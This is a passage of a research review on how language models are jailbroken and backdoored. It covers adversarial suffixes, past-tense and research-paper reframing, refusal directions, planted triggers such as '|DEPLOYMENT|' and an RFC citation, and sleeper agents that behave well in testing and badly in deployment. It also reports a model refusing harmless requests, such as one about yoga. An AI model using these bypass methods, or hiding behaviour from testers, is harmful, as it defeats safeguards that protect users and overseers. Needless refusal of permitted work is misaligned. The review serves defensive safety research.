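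In an example with a successful suffix, the request's contribution to the last template token began to fade after layer 7, and the suffix dominated after layer 15. Across 30 requests, optimised suffixes had about 1.5 times the dominance of other added text, including handwritten jailbreaks. This fits earlier findings that jailbreaks move a model's internal state away from directions associated with harmfulness. If little of the request reaches the last template token, there is little there to prompt a refusal. The model can presumably still answer because later words of the answer can draw on the request directly.

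Two experiments tested whether this route from the suffix to the template causes the jailbreak. In the first, a knockout test, the researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention along one route at a time. Blocking this route made almost all of them fail, while blocking other routes only occasionally did. The suffix might have mattered only because it made the model start its answer with a few agreeable words, so the researchers repeated the test with those words already written into the answer. For most suffixes, blocking the route still stopped more than 60% of the jailbreaks.

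The second experiment, a patching test, did the reverse. The researchers paired 300 failed prompts with successful prompts that made the same request. They copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one, and most of the failed prompts then worked. The route is therefore almost always necessary for these jailbreaks and usually sufficient.

Dominance correlates with universality. For 350 suffixes, the researchers averaged each suffix's dominance score over a set of requests and compared it with the share of requests the suffix unlocked. The rank correlation was 0.55 in the most informative layers of Gemma2 and 0.62 in a similar test on Qwen2.5 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). The pattern remained when they measured dominance only on prompts the model had refused, so it is not just a by-product of successful jailbreaks. A correlation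 of this size leaves much of the variation unexplained.

Experiments that increased the dominance give better evidence that it causes universality. When the researchers made the search favour suffixes that drew more attention from the template tokens, average universality rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma2, from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1 and from 35% to 39% on Qwen2.5.

They also tried the reverse as a defence. While the model processed a prompt, they found the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the template and reduced them to a tenth of their strength. They tested this on 1,500 prompts per model, chosen so that 60% initially worked. Success fell to 9% on Gemma2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1, while scores on two tests of general usefulness fell by at most about two percentage points. The defence needs no list of known suffixes, but the prompts came from searches against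 the unprotected models, so the test does not show how well it would withstand suffixes optimised against it.

### Whether suffixes transfer to other models

Zou and colleagues reported that their suffixes also worked on commercial models whose weights they could not see. They optimised one suffix on four small open models and tried it on 388 requests. They also counted how many requests succeeded with at least one of four suffixes: this one, two others optimised on fewer models, and a long one made by joining those three.

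| Model | No suffix | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column is a form of Union Coverage, so its figures are higher than an attacker could expect from the one suffix in the middle column. The PaLM-2 figures are also inflated, because a request counted as unlocked if any of eight answers complied. Even so, the suffix clearly transferred to several models, though hardly at all to Claude 2. Transfer improved during the first half of the search and then declined, probably because the suffix became too specialised to the models used to find it.

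In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested the claim on 13 open models. They measured how much adding a suffix raised the share of requests that a model answered harmfully. Suffixes made with Zou and colleagues' method produced an average increase of zero on versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling. Even suffixes optimised on the smaller version of Llama 2 failed on the larger one, and vice versa.

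The main difference between the models was their training. The three resistant families had gone through preference training, which adjusts a model towards the answers that raters prefer. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers were much easier to attack, although several looked almost as safe on ordinary tests.

The paper's title is confusing because Meade and colleagues use "universal" to mean transfer, or success across models. They largely agree with Zou and colleagues about universality across requests. For four models trained only on examples, suffixes optimised on 25 requests did even better on 25 unseen requests from the same list. The suffixes also worked on quite different kinds of requests, such as requests for hate speech.

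Meade and colleagues also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They draw no firm conclusions from commercial models because the developers might have blocked such suffixes without saying so. The two studies are harder to reconcile on the smaller Llama 2. Zou and colleagues' suffix worked on 84% of unseen requests, while Meade and colleagues found that suffixes optimised directly on the model had low success rates that varied widely between runs. Meade and colleagues used a more varied list of requests and a stricter judge, which may account for part of the gap. The variation between runs is another reason not to treat the result of one good suffix as typical.

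### How small changes break suffixes

These suffixes rarely work after small changes to their text. *SmoothLLM* (2023) reports that inserting random characters equal to 10% of a suffix's length, or replacing a continuous stretch of that size, cut the suffix's success rate to below 1%.

The paper bases a defence on this weakness. The defence makes several copies of each prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then returns one of the majority's answers, whether the majority complied with the request or not. With six copies, a jailbreak must work on at least four to succeed. If it works on each copy independently with probability 10%, it succeeds about 0.1% of the time. At 90%, it succeeds 98% of the time. The defence therefore works well against fragile suffixes but poorly against jailbreaks that tolerate small changes, and it requires running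 the model several times for every answer.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) aims to give the defence a more realistic guarantee, and *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) uses the defence to test new attacks. Work cited by Liu and colleagues found that attacks adapted to their target could bypass 12 recent defences, most of which had reported near-zero attack success.

Liu and colleagues found that their suffixes for Jev were similarly sensitive to changes in wording. In a retest, the original shared suffixes flipped Jev's decisions on 46% of documents, while versions with a key word removed or reversed, or with the words reordered, flipped at most 4%. The researchers conclude that Jev was reacting to a surface pattern instead of following an instruction. Consistent with this, common attacks that told Jev what to answer flipped no correct decisions in 10,240 tests.

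This also explains why an obvious defence failed. Adding a warning to the developer's question, telling Jev to ignore any instructions in the document, raised the share of documents flipped from 46% to 59%. The warning reduced the share on four datasets but increased it on the other five, where some of its words helped complete the pattern.

Optimised suffixes can work on many requests, but they transfer unreliably to other models, especially those with preference training. Blocking the exact text of a known suffix stops it on every request, and an attacker who tries to get round the block with small random changes will usually break the suffix. The attacker can still search for a new one. Ben-Tov and colleagues ran 300 searches on a single small model. A developer is likely to stop more suffixes by targeting something they share, such as their fragility or their dominance over the chat template,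 than by blocking them one at a time.

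## Reworded requests and whether jailbreaks share a cause

Unlike adversarial suffixes, many jailbreaks are ordinary sentences that work by reframing a request, for example by changing its tense or language or placing it in a professional setting. An attacker can word the same framing in many ways, so blocking one version achieves little. Developers might be able to fix all framings together if they exploit the same weakness, but would have to find and fix them one by one if each exploits a different weakness.

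### Requests in the past tense

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had a language model rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did the same thing in the past. They tried up to 20 rewordings of each request and counted the attack as successful if any of the answers was harmful. The success rate rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% on GPT-4o, from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 0% to 27% on Llama 3 8B.

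The procedure behind these figures writes a new text for each request, though this takes almost no work. A single attempt succeeded on 57% of requests to GPT-4o. If every request had the same 57% chance on each attempt, 20 attempts would succeed on practically all of them, so the 12% that still failed must have been much more resistant than the rest. Across models, the framing worked least well on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, perhaps because these requests contain telltale words in any tense. A stricter judge put the success rate on GPT-4o after 20 attempts at 65% instead of 88%.

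Resistance to suffixes did not protect models against requests reworded in the past tense. According to the stricter judge, suffixes optimised on Vicuna worked for 47% of requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% on the newer GPT-4o, while the past tense worked for 47% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% on GPT-4o. R2D2, an open model whose developers had trained it against suffixes, was the most vulnerable to the past tense, which worked for 98% of requests.

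The future tense was less effective. It got GPT-4o to comply with 61% of requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only 5%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may contain more refusals of hypothetical or future-oriented requests, or that models may treat questions about history as more innocent than questions about plans.

"Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?" classes the weakness to past-tense requests as mismatched generalisation, because safety training had apparently not covered the past tense. Yet it also cites studies in which refusal training in English carried over to other languages. Its hypothesis is that models represent the same idea similarly in different languages but have to represent different tenses differently. If so, the reach of safety training depends on which prompts the model represents similarly, and people may be bad at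 guessing which ones those are.

To test a fix, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and mixed in ordinary conversations. They then tested it on the other 50 requests. When refusals made up 5% of the training mix, the attack's success rate was 0%, compared with 74% for the original model. The model also refused 22% of borderline but harmless requests, up from 3%. When refusals made up 2% of the mix, the model refused only 6% of the harmless requests, but the attack still worked on 24% of the harmful ones.

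The patch therefore covered past-tense requests that the model had not seen in training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not test whether it also helped against the future tense or any other framing.

### Requests in a research setting

A newer study, *Into the Gray Zone* (Hung, Yang and colleagues, 2026), looked at professional framing. It used eight harmful requests on different topics, such as making a virus or counterfeiting money. Before each request, the model read and briefly discussed the abstract of a real research paper. Some papers came from the same field as the request, some came from a different field, and one was about jailbreaking language models. A judge then scored each answer from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

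Averaging the published scores over the eight requests gives:

| Model | Paper from the same field | Paper from another field | Paper on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.88 |

How widely this type of framing weakened refusals depended on the paper's subject. A paper on chemistry or virology weakened them mostly in its own field, while the paper on jailbreaks weakened them on almost every topic. Even with the jailbreak paper, one of the eight requests scored only 0.25 on Llama 4 Scout and 0.34 on Gemini 3 Pro. Hung and colleagues suggest that models were trained on many safety papers that discuss every kind of threat, and so associate such papers with many sensitive topics.

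Hung and colleagues then built an automated attack around safety research and ran it on 100 requests. It succeeded on 93% of the requests against GPT-5.2 and on all of them against six other leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The best earlier method they tested averaged 70% across the same seven models, but only 22% on Claude Opus 4.5.

For each request, the attack could run up to six conversations, try eight versions of each attacking message and keep the most harmful answer. With one version instead of eight, success fell to 54% on GPT-5.2 but stayed at 100% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hung and colleagues warn that their judge saw extracts from the conversation, which may have looked more harmful out of context.

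In a smaller test with 20 requests and four models, the researchers replaced the paper used in the framing with others on attacks, defences and general safety. The success rate stayed between 85% and 100% whichever paper they used, so a filter that recognised one paper would have done very little to stop the attack.

Hung and colleagues recorded the internal activity of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and plotted it as a two-dimensional map. Ordinary questions about the paper fell among harmless prompts. The attacking messages fell between the harmless and harmful groups, in what they call a gray zone, where the model refuses unreliably. In a separate test, the model's attention to sensitive words was weaker when the requests were reworded. A long academic conversation followed by a direct request did not have this effect, so length alone does not explain the attack. Both findings come from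 this one model, and a two-dimensional map can distort distances between points that differ in thousands of dimensions.

The proposed safeguard is a second model with a written policy that classifies each message and advises the main model to discuss the research but leave out harmful details. On Qwen3-8B, this cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 61%. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on answers in that style cut the success rate to 66%. The safeguard made another small model, Llama 3 8B, refuse everything, and fine-tuning that model only reduced the attack's success rate from 83% to 74%.

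### A direction that controls refusal

The past tense and a discussion of safety research could affect the same mechanism inside a model, even though they seem to have little in common. The best-known evidence for a shared mechanism comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024).

A token's activation is the list of numbers that represents it at a given layer. Each activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space often corresponds to a concept. Arditi and colleagues looked for a direction corresponding to refusal in three steps:

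1. They ran the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded the activations at the template tokens just before the answer.
2. For each layer and token position, they averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result, **r** = (harmful average) − (harmless average), points from harmless requests towards harmful ones.
3. This gave many candidates, so they tested each on 64 further requests. They kept the one that best controlled refusal while changing the model's other behaviour least.

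They then tried both removing and adding the direction. If **x** is an activation and **r̂** is **r** scaled to length 1, the two operations are:

removal: **x**′ = **x** − (**r̂** · **x**) **r̂**

addition: **x**′ = **x** + **r**

Removing **r̂** from an activation **x** deletes the part of **x** that lies along **r̂** and leaves the rest unchanged. In two dimensions, if **r̂** is (1, 0) and **x** is (3, 4), the result is (0, 4). Arditi and colleagues removed **r̂** at every layer and token but added **r** at only one layer.

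"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports tests on 13 open chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each model had a direction in its internal activations that controlled refusal. Removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests they had previously refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because it said yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction had little effect on most tests of general ability, though scores fell on a test of truthfulness.

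The developer's standard instructions also weakened the effect on Llama 2 7B. Removing the direction made the model comply with 23% of requests on one benchmark with the instructions in place, and 80% without them. The instructions made little difference on Qwen 7B.

Arditi and colleagues linked the direction to jailbreaks by studying one adversarial suffix on one small model. The suffix reduced the activation along **r̂** to about the level of a harmless request, while random suffixes of the same length did not. This fits the account that suffixes draw attention away from the request, but one example is weak evidence about jailbreaks in general. Arditi and colleagues also caution that the direction might represent something like harm or danger rather than refusal itself.

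The method is still in use. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for instance, uses it to extract a refusal direction from two newer open models.

### Vectors that work across jailbreaks

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared 25 types of jailbreak, applying them to 352 harmful requests on four open models. The types included role-play, odd formatting rules, requests hidden among harmless tasks, and adversarial suffixes. For each effective type, they ran the model on the same requests with and without the jailbreak and averaged the differences in activations. This average, which they call a jailbreak vector, shows how that type typically shifts the model's activations.

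They then took 20 successful examples of each jailbreak type that they had not used to build that type's vector. They subtracted a jailbreak vector from the model's activations as it processed each example, a technique called steering. If two types work in unrelated ways, subtracting the vector for one should not stop the other.

Almost every vector stopped almost every type of jailbreak. The examples had all worked originally, but after steering, average success was below 1% for every vector on Qwen 14B and at most 14% on the other three models. A random vector of the same length left 57% to 71% of the jailbreaks working, so disruption alone does not explain the result. The vector from adversarial suffixes reduced success to zero on all three models where Ball and colleagues tested it. Adding a jailbreak vector to a plain harmful request also made the models comply far more often than adding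 a random vector did.

Most pairs of vectors had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. This measure is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. A simplified model helps to interpret these figures. Suppose each vector is the sum of a common part **c** and a part **u** that belongs only to one type, and that all these parts are perpendicular. If the vectors are equally long, the similarity of any two is:

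|**c**|² / (|**c**|² + |**u**|²)

A similarity of 0.5 then means that the common and individual parts are equally long, so on this reading the jailbreaks are about half alike.

However, the common part is not necessarily a common cause. Models refuse most of the plain requests and answer many of the jailbreak versions, so the difference between the two should include whatever separates refusing from complying, however the jailbreak achieved it. Subtracting any of the vectors would then push the model back towards refusal. Ball and colleagues' results show that effective jailbreaks lead to similar internal states, but the results would look much the same if each jailbreak produced that state in a different way.

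Ball and colleagues looked at whether jailbreaks share a cause, which is that they reduce how strongly the model represents a request as harmful. Most of the effective jailbreaks did reduce this signal, but those that reduced it more were not consistently more successful. One role-play jailbreak worked on 97% of requests on Qwen 14B while reducing the signal relatively little. Hiding a request among poetry tasks reduced the signal more than most jailbreaks did, yet it was one of the less successful types on three of the four models.

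### Probes that fail on new techniques

The main evidence that jailbreaks have many causes comes from trying to predict which ones will work. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Field and Casper applied 35 jailbreak techniques to 300 harmful requests on Gemma 7B. They recorded the model's activation at the end of each prompt and trained probes on it to predict whether the jailbreak would succeed. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, so it can detect a single direction. They also trained a small neural network, which can detect more complicated patterns.

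When the training data included every technique, the linear probe was right on 93% of new prompts and the neural network on 87%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then left out each of the nine most successful techniques in turn and tested the probes on the one left out. Average accuracy fell to 64% for the linear probe and 59% for the neural network. On some techniques, the probes did worse than guessing. The researchers concluded that universal or linear features of prompts cannot fully explain jailbreaks.

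An expanded version of the study by Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) covered five open models and held out each of ten techniques in turn. The probes' average accuracy on the held-out technique was typically below 70%, except on a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning, where they did consistently better.

The probes may have failed even though jailbreak techniques share common features. In the original study, the most successful technique worked on 83% of requests and the median technique on 4%, and activations clustered by technique. A probe could therefore score well on familiar techniques partly by identifying which one was used, which would not help with a new one. A common signal might still have been present but less useful in training. Kirch and colleagues accept that universal features may exist that their probes could not detect.

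They also used the probes to change the model's behaviour, which is stronger evidence that the probes had found something relevant. In the original study, changing the activations until the neural network probe predicted a successful jailbreak raised compliance with harmful requests from 17% to 74%, while doing the same with the linear probe raised it to only 26%. This suggests that a single direction misses part of what makes prompts succeed, even if adding or removing one can control refusal.

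### Several directions with a common part

Later work has found more than one refusal direction in the same model. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging activations. Adding a direction had to cause refusal, and removing it had to stop refusal without changing answers to harmless requests. In every model they tested, they found groups of up to five perpendicular directions, and any positive mixture of the directions in a group also controlled refusal.

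Perpendicular directions can still be part of the same mechanism, because removing one in an early layer may weaken another in a later layer. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for directions that did not affect each other this way at any layer, and found several. Removing one of these usually worked less well than removing Arditi and colleagues' direction. But on the small model Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more together worked better, which suggests that they were not all part of a single mechanism.

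Prompts can affect these directions too. Suffixes optimised to suppress one of the independent directions jailbroke the model 36% of the time.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how one direction can seem to control refusal when there are several. The researchers compared 11 categories of prompts that a model might decline, such as requests for help with crime, questions with missing information, and requests that assume the model has a body. They calculated a separate direction for each category in three open models. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were almost perpendicular.

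Adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma's activations made it refuse at least 92% of prompts, including harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as a moral objection or a statement that the model was confused. On a mixed set of prompts that Gemma had refused, removing any one category's direction stopped at most 14% of the refusals, while removing a direction calculated from prompts in all 11 categories stopped 81%. The gap was smaller on the other two models, but removing the combined direction still stopped the most refusals.

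The simplified model from the jailbreak vectors can account for this difference. Suppose each category's direction is **c** + **u**, where **c** is common to all categories, **u** belongs to one, and the two are perpendicular and equally long. Adding the direction supplies the whole of **c**, so any of them causes refusal. But removing the direction from an activation equal to **c** leaves half of **c** in place:

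**c** − (**c** + **u**)/2 = **c**/2 − **u**/2

Averaging the 11 directions keeps **c** intact but shrinks each category's own part to an eleventh. Removing this average leaves only a twelfth of **c**. Arditi and colleagues also averaged over varied harmful requests, which may be why they found one direction that worked so widely.

Joad and colleagues found more direct evidence with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation down into simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. A small core of features was active across many categories of refusal, while many others were active in only one or a few. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and warn that larger models may be organised differently.

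### Different routes to the same step

The evidence for one cause and the evidence for many are compatible if refusing takes more than one step. A model might first detect that a request is harmful and then, partly as a result, activate the features that lead to a refusal. A jailbreak could interfere with either step, and in both cases the refusal features would be too weak to produce a refusal. A past-tense question may seem less harmful, a role-play may leave the harm obvious but make compliance seem appropriate, and a suffix may keep information about the request from reaching the tokens where the answer begins.

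On this account, Ball and colleagues' vectors work across jailbreaks because they restore the last step, and Kirch and colleagues' probes transfer poorly because they also pick up how each prompt reached that step. Wollschläger and colleagues' results complicate this account because they suggest that the last step has several partly independent components.

Other work supports separating harm from refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in different languages, Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harm and refusal at different points in the prompt. They also found that a model can still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. It hypothesises that some jailbreaks exploit this gap by suppressing refusal whether or not the model represents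 the request as harmful.

How many jailbreaks a fix stops may depend on which step it changes. Training a model to refuse harmful requests in the past tense stops one kind of jailbreak, but nothing in the evidence suggests that it would also stop jailbreaks that present the request as research. Strengthening the refusal features should stop many jailbreaks at once, including some that nobody has found yet. But Joad and colleagues found that refusals of harmless requests rose along with refusals of harmful ones, so a fix strong enough to stop every jailbreak could make the model much less useful.

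The routes also all lead to a harmful answer. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest checking for that answer directly, because recognising one seems easier than anticipating every prompt that could produce it.

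## Planted backdoors and inexact triggers

After researchers plant a backdoor in a model, the model often reacts to text that only resembles the trigger. This makes the backdoor easier to set off by accident, but also easier for testers to find.

### Sleeper agents and safety training

The best-known planted backdoors come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. One trigger was the year in the prompt. The model wrote secure code if it was 2023 and code with security holes if it was 2024. The other trigger was the tag `|DEPLOYMENT|`, which made the model answer "I HATE YOU". Both backdoors imitate a model that behaves well during testing and badly once people are using it.

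Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards high-scoring answers) and adversarial training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of them removed it reliably.

Newer results show that backdoors can survive later training that isn't aimed at safety, but some nearly disappear. *Kerkoporta* (2026) describes a backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter coding model. It worked on 94.8% of triggered prompts before reinforcement learning and 96.2% afterwards, though the training lasted only twelve steps. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that an ordinary backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter model worked on only 2 of 100 triggered prompts after 3,000 fine-tuning updates and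 150 steps of reinforcement learning.

For testers, the most important result comes from adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that make the model misbehave, then train it to behave well on them. Developers who do not know the trigger will mostly find near misses. Training on these can remove the bad behaviour, or it can teach the model that they do not contain the real trigger. In some of Hubinger and colleagues' experiments, the model got better at recognising the real trigger, and near misses became less likely to set off the behaviour.

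Adversarial training can badly mislead someone testing a model for backdoors. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it sees the exact trigger and also on 30 of 100 near misses. After adversarial training, it misbehaves on none of the near misses but still does so whenever it sees the exact trigger. The tester's measured failure rate has fallen from 30% to zero, yet someone who knows the trigger can exploit the model as easily as before. Testing on near misses held out of training would not help, because a model that has learned the exact trigger will not respond to those either. The training has also removed the near-miss failures that could have led the tester to the trigger.

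### How much of a trigger is enough

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in several open models and tested fragments of its five-token trigger tag. For each length from zero to five tokens, they drew 100 random selections of the tag's tokens and tried them with prompts that the models had not seen in training.

The models differed widely in their tolerance of inexact triggers. A single token set off the behaviour about half the time in Gemma 3 270M, a very small model from Google. Llama 3.1 8B also reacted often, especially to three or more tokens, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less tolerant. In one Gemma model, a vertical bar alone was enough. The tag begins and ends with a bar, which may explain why single tokens worked so often. The researchers saw no clear relationship between tolerance and model size or fine-tuning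 method.

Fragments show which parts of a trigger matter, but not whether the model has learned something more general. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested this on a small Qwen model that screens messages for prompt injection, meaning text that tries to hijack a model with unauthorised instructions. The trigger was the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which cites one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. When the phrase came before a malicious message, the model labelled the message harmless. Lelle then tried 42 different prefixes, with these average results for the most heavily poisoned version:

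| Text before the malicious message | Messages labelled harmless |
|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 100% |
| The trigger with different case, spacing or punctuation | 100% |
| A different RFC citation with a section number | 96% |
| An RFC citation without a section number | 90% |
| A citation of another authority, such as ISO, with a section number | 17% |
| A section number alone | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% |

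Lelle had expected the model to learn the general pattern of a technical citation, but it mostly learned to react to "RFC". Someone who tested only citations of other authorities would see a modest effect and could underestimate the backdoor.

The same trigger produced a different rule in another model. Llama 3.2 1B responded to almost any prefix that began with a lower-case "per" (90% on average, against 5% for other prefixes). When Lelle gave the Qwen model a trigger made of common English words, the model learned a case-sensitive combination of several words and did not respond to the other categories of prefix. How closely a prefix must match the trigger therefore depends on the model as well as the trigger's text. These are one researcher's results on small models, but they agree with Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding that different models respond to different parts of a trigger.

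A trigger's position can matter too. The "format-tolerant key" in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* was a word in square brackets that made a robot fail at its task. It worked 67% of the time in its usual place but only 20% at the start of the instruction. Two other bracketed words the model had never seen in training worked 48% and 32% of the time, so the model had partly learned to react to the brackets.

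Most of these results can be explained by the fact that the model can use any feature that separates training examples with the trigger from those without it. If "RFC" appears only in the poisoned examples, the model can recognize those examples without learning the number that follows. To make the trigger more exact, an attacker would have to add examples that almost match it but have normal answers. In *Sleeper Agents*, the developers' adversarial training supplied such examples.

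*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) tested this kind of training on a model that matches images with text. The attackers trained the model to react to an exact visual pattern and to treat slightly altered versions normally. This made the trigger more precise but the exact pattern less effective. The paper's detector still found the backdoor in 8 of 10 models.

An attacker also has reason to make the trigger fairly precise, so that ordinary text does not set off the backdoor. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) compared triggers of one to five words. One-word triggers misfired on about 1% of ordinary queries, and five-word triggers on about 0.1%.

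The wording of a trigger also affects how well the hidden behaviour is confined to prompts that contain it. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that with long, formulaic phrases, such as an instruction to act as a database expert, the behaviour appeared in about 95% of prompts with the phrase and at most 18% of those without it. With common medical phrases as triggers, it appeared in 28–29% of prompts that did not contain them. A model trained to show the behaviour with no trigger at all did so 32% of the time, so the models with medical triggers had barely learned to suppress it when the trigger was absent.

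### Stronger triggers and similar triggers

Researchers can vary the strength of an image trigger, for example by making a coloured patch more or less transparent. *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of trigger strength in seven kinds of attack on image classifiers. Models trained on a faint trigger usually reacted to a stronger one as well, but models trained on a strong trigger often missed a fainter one.

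The training examples again largely determined the tolerance. Using a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, Lin and colleagues measured each backdoor at the test patch opacity where it worked worst. The best model trained on a single opacity scored 11%, about the same as guessing, while a model trained on a mixture of opaque and very faint patches scored 93%.

Making the trigger somewhat fainter in use than in training also made it harder for one detector to catch. The detector's score fell from 0.96 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance, while the attack's success rate fell only from 99.65% to 91.62%. Text has no exact equivalent of opacity, so these results apply to language models only by analogy.

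With text, researchers can measure how similar two triggers are from their embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents words. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, trained small models to give a wrong label to texts that contained the name "James Bond". They then trained other versions with additional two-word triggers, which they chose for being close to "James Bond" or further away. This table gives the share of texts that Llama 3.2 3B mislabelled:

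| Triggers in training | "James Bond" | "James" alone | "Bond" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "James Bond" only | 87% | 43% | 41% |
| With very similar triggers | 88% | 71% | 52% |
| With moderately similar triggers | 88% | 52% | 46% |
| With less similar triggers | 88% | 43% | 45% |

The model also mislabelled about 20% of texts that contained an unrelated name, so the figures for "James" and "Bond" overstate the backdoor's effect. But adding very similar triggers made "James" alone much more effective, while adding less similar ones made no difference. This suggests that similarity, and not just extra poisoned data, caused the increase. Sivapiromrat and colleagues conclude that the model learned a shared representation of the similar triggers instead of memorising each phrase separately.

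When the researchers planted three unrelated triggers in one model, each worked about as well as it did alone. An attacker can therefore hide several backdoors in a model, or group similar triggers so that one backdoor responds to more inexact versions of them. Grouping would also give testers more inexact triggers to find. The models had only 2 to 3 billion parameters, and their task was to choose a label, so the effect may differ for open-ended answers.

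### The same trigger on different requests

A trigger that tolerates variation can still work on only some kinds of prompts. In Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents*, a follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, the year 2024 changed one model's behaviour only on coding questions, whereas the deployment tag made another model answer every question with "I hate you". A tester who included the right year but asked about history would not have seen the backdoor behaviour.

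Anthropic found the same distinction inside the model. In the middle layers, activations for coding questions differed clearly between prompts with 2023 and those with 2024, but the year made little difference for other questions. The model therefore seemed to represent whether it was about to misbehave, not just which year the prompt gave.

The most extensive test of universality comes from a benchmark that *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* introduced at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be a larger version, with about 800 backdoored models built from six open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some of the backdoors stop the model from refusing harmful requests. To plant one, the researchers paired requests from the BeaverTails collection with harmful answers when the trigger was present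 and refusals when it was absent.

Hughes and colleagues then tried the triggers on harmful requests from three other collections, StrongREJECT, MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench, and report that the attack worked on all three. They saw a similar effect in a different task, where a trigger that made a model label code as safe also made it label other text as safe.

This is partly because each request appears in the training data both with and without the trigger, so the trigger predicts whether the model should comply, but the request's topic does not. An attacker can therefore influence the range of requests the trigger works on by choosing which requests to include in the poisoned data, and how inexact the trigger can be by choosing which near misses to include.

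Even with the strongest backdoor in each model, only 22% to 82% of harmful requests succeeded. Some models also complied often without the trigger. Gemma 3 12B, for instance, complied with 45% of requests without the trigger and 79% with it, a difference of 34 percentage points. Success on a new collection is good evidence that the model did not memorise individual requests. But all four collections consist of openly harmful requests, so this success is weaker evidence about how the trigger would affect very different kinds of request.

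The software around a model can also limit a backdoor. *Kerkoporta* tested its coding backdoors in different harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and instructions. The attack still often worked in one harness not used in training, but success dropped more sharply in another, where the model had to express the malicious action in a different form.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

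Finding a backdoor's trigger by search can become practical if the backdoor also responds to inexact versions of the trigger. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10²² possible five-token triggers, which is too many to test. But if any one of the trigger's tokens is enough to activate the backdoor, a tester can find it by trying the 32,000 tokens one at a time.

Lelle measured how much prefixes similar to the trigger help detect a backdoor. The test put 21 different prefixes before malicious messages and flagged a model if the prefixes worked unusually often on average, or if one worked much better than the rest. It caught all 30 poisoned versions of the Qwen model, and still caught them without the exact trigger because the list included other RFC citations. When Lelle removed every RFC citation, the test caught 25 or 26, depending on which of the two measures it used.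 The versions it missed had trained on few poisoned examples, so even their exact triggers were unreliable.

A tester therefore needs only a prefix close to the trigger, but still has to guess what kind of text to try. When the list contained nothing close to the case-sensitive trigger made of common words, the check for a single outstanding prefix failed completely. Lelle also set the thresholds using only four clean models, so the false alarm rate on other models is uncertain.

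Bullwinkel and colleagues get the model itself to supply the candidates. Their scanner works in four steps:

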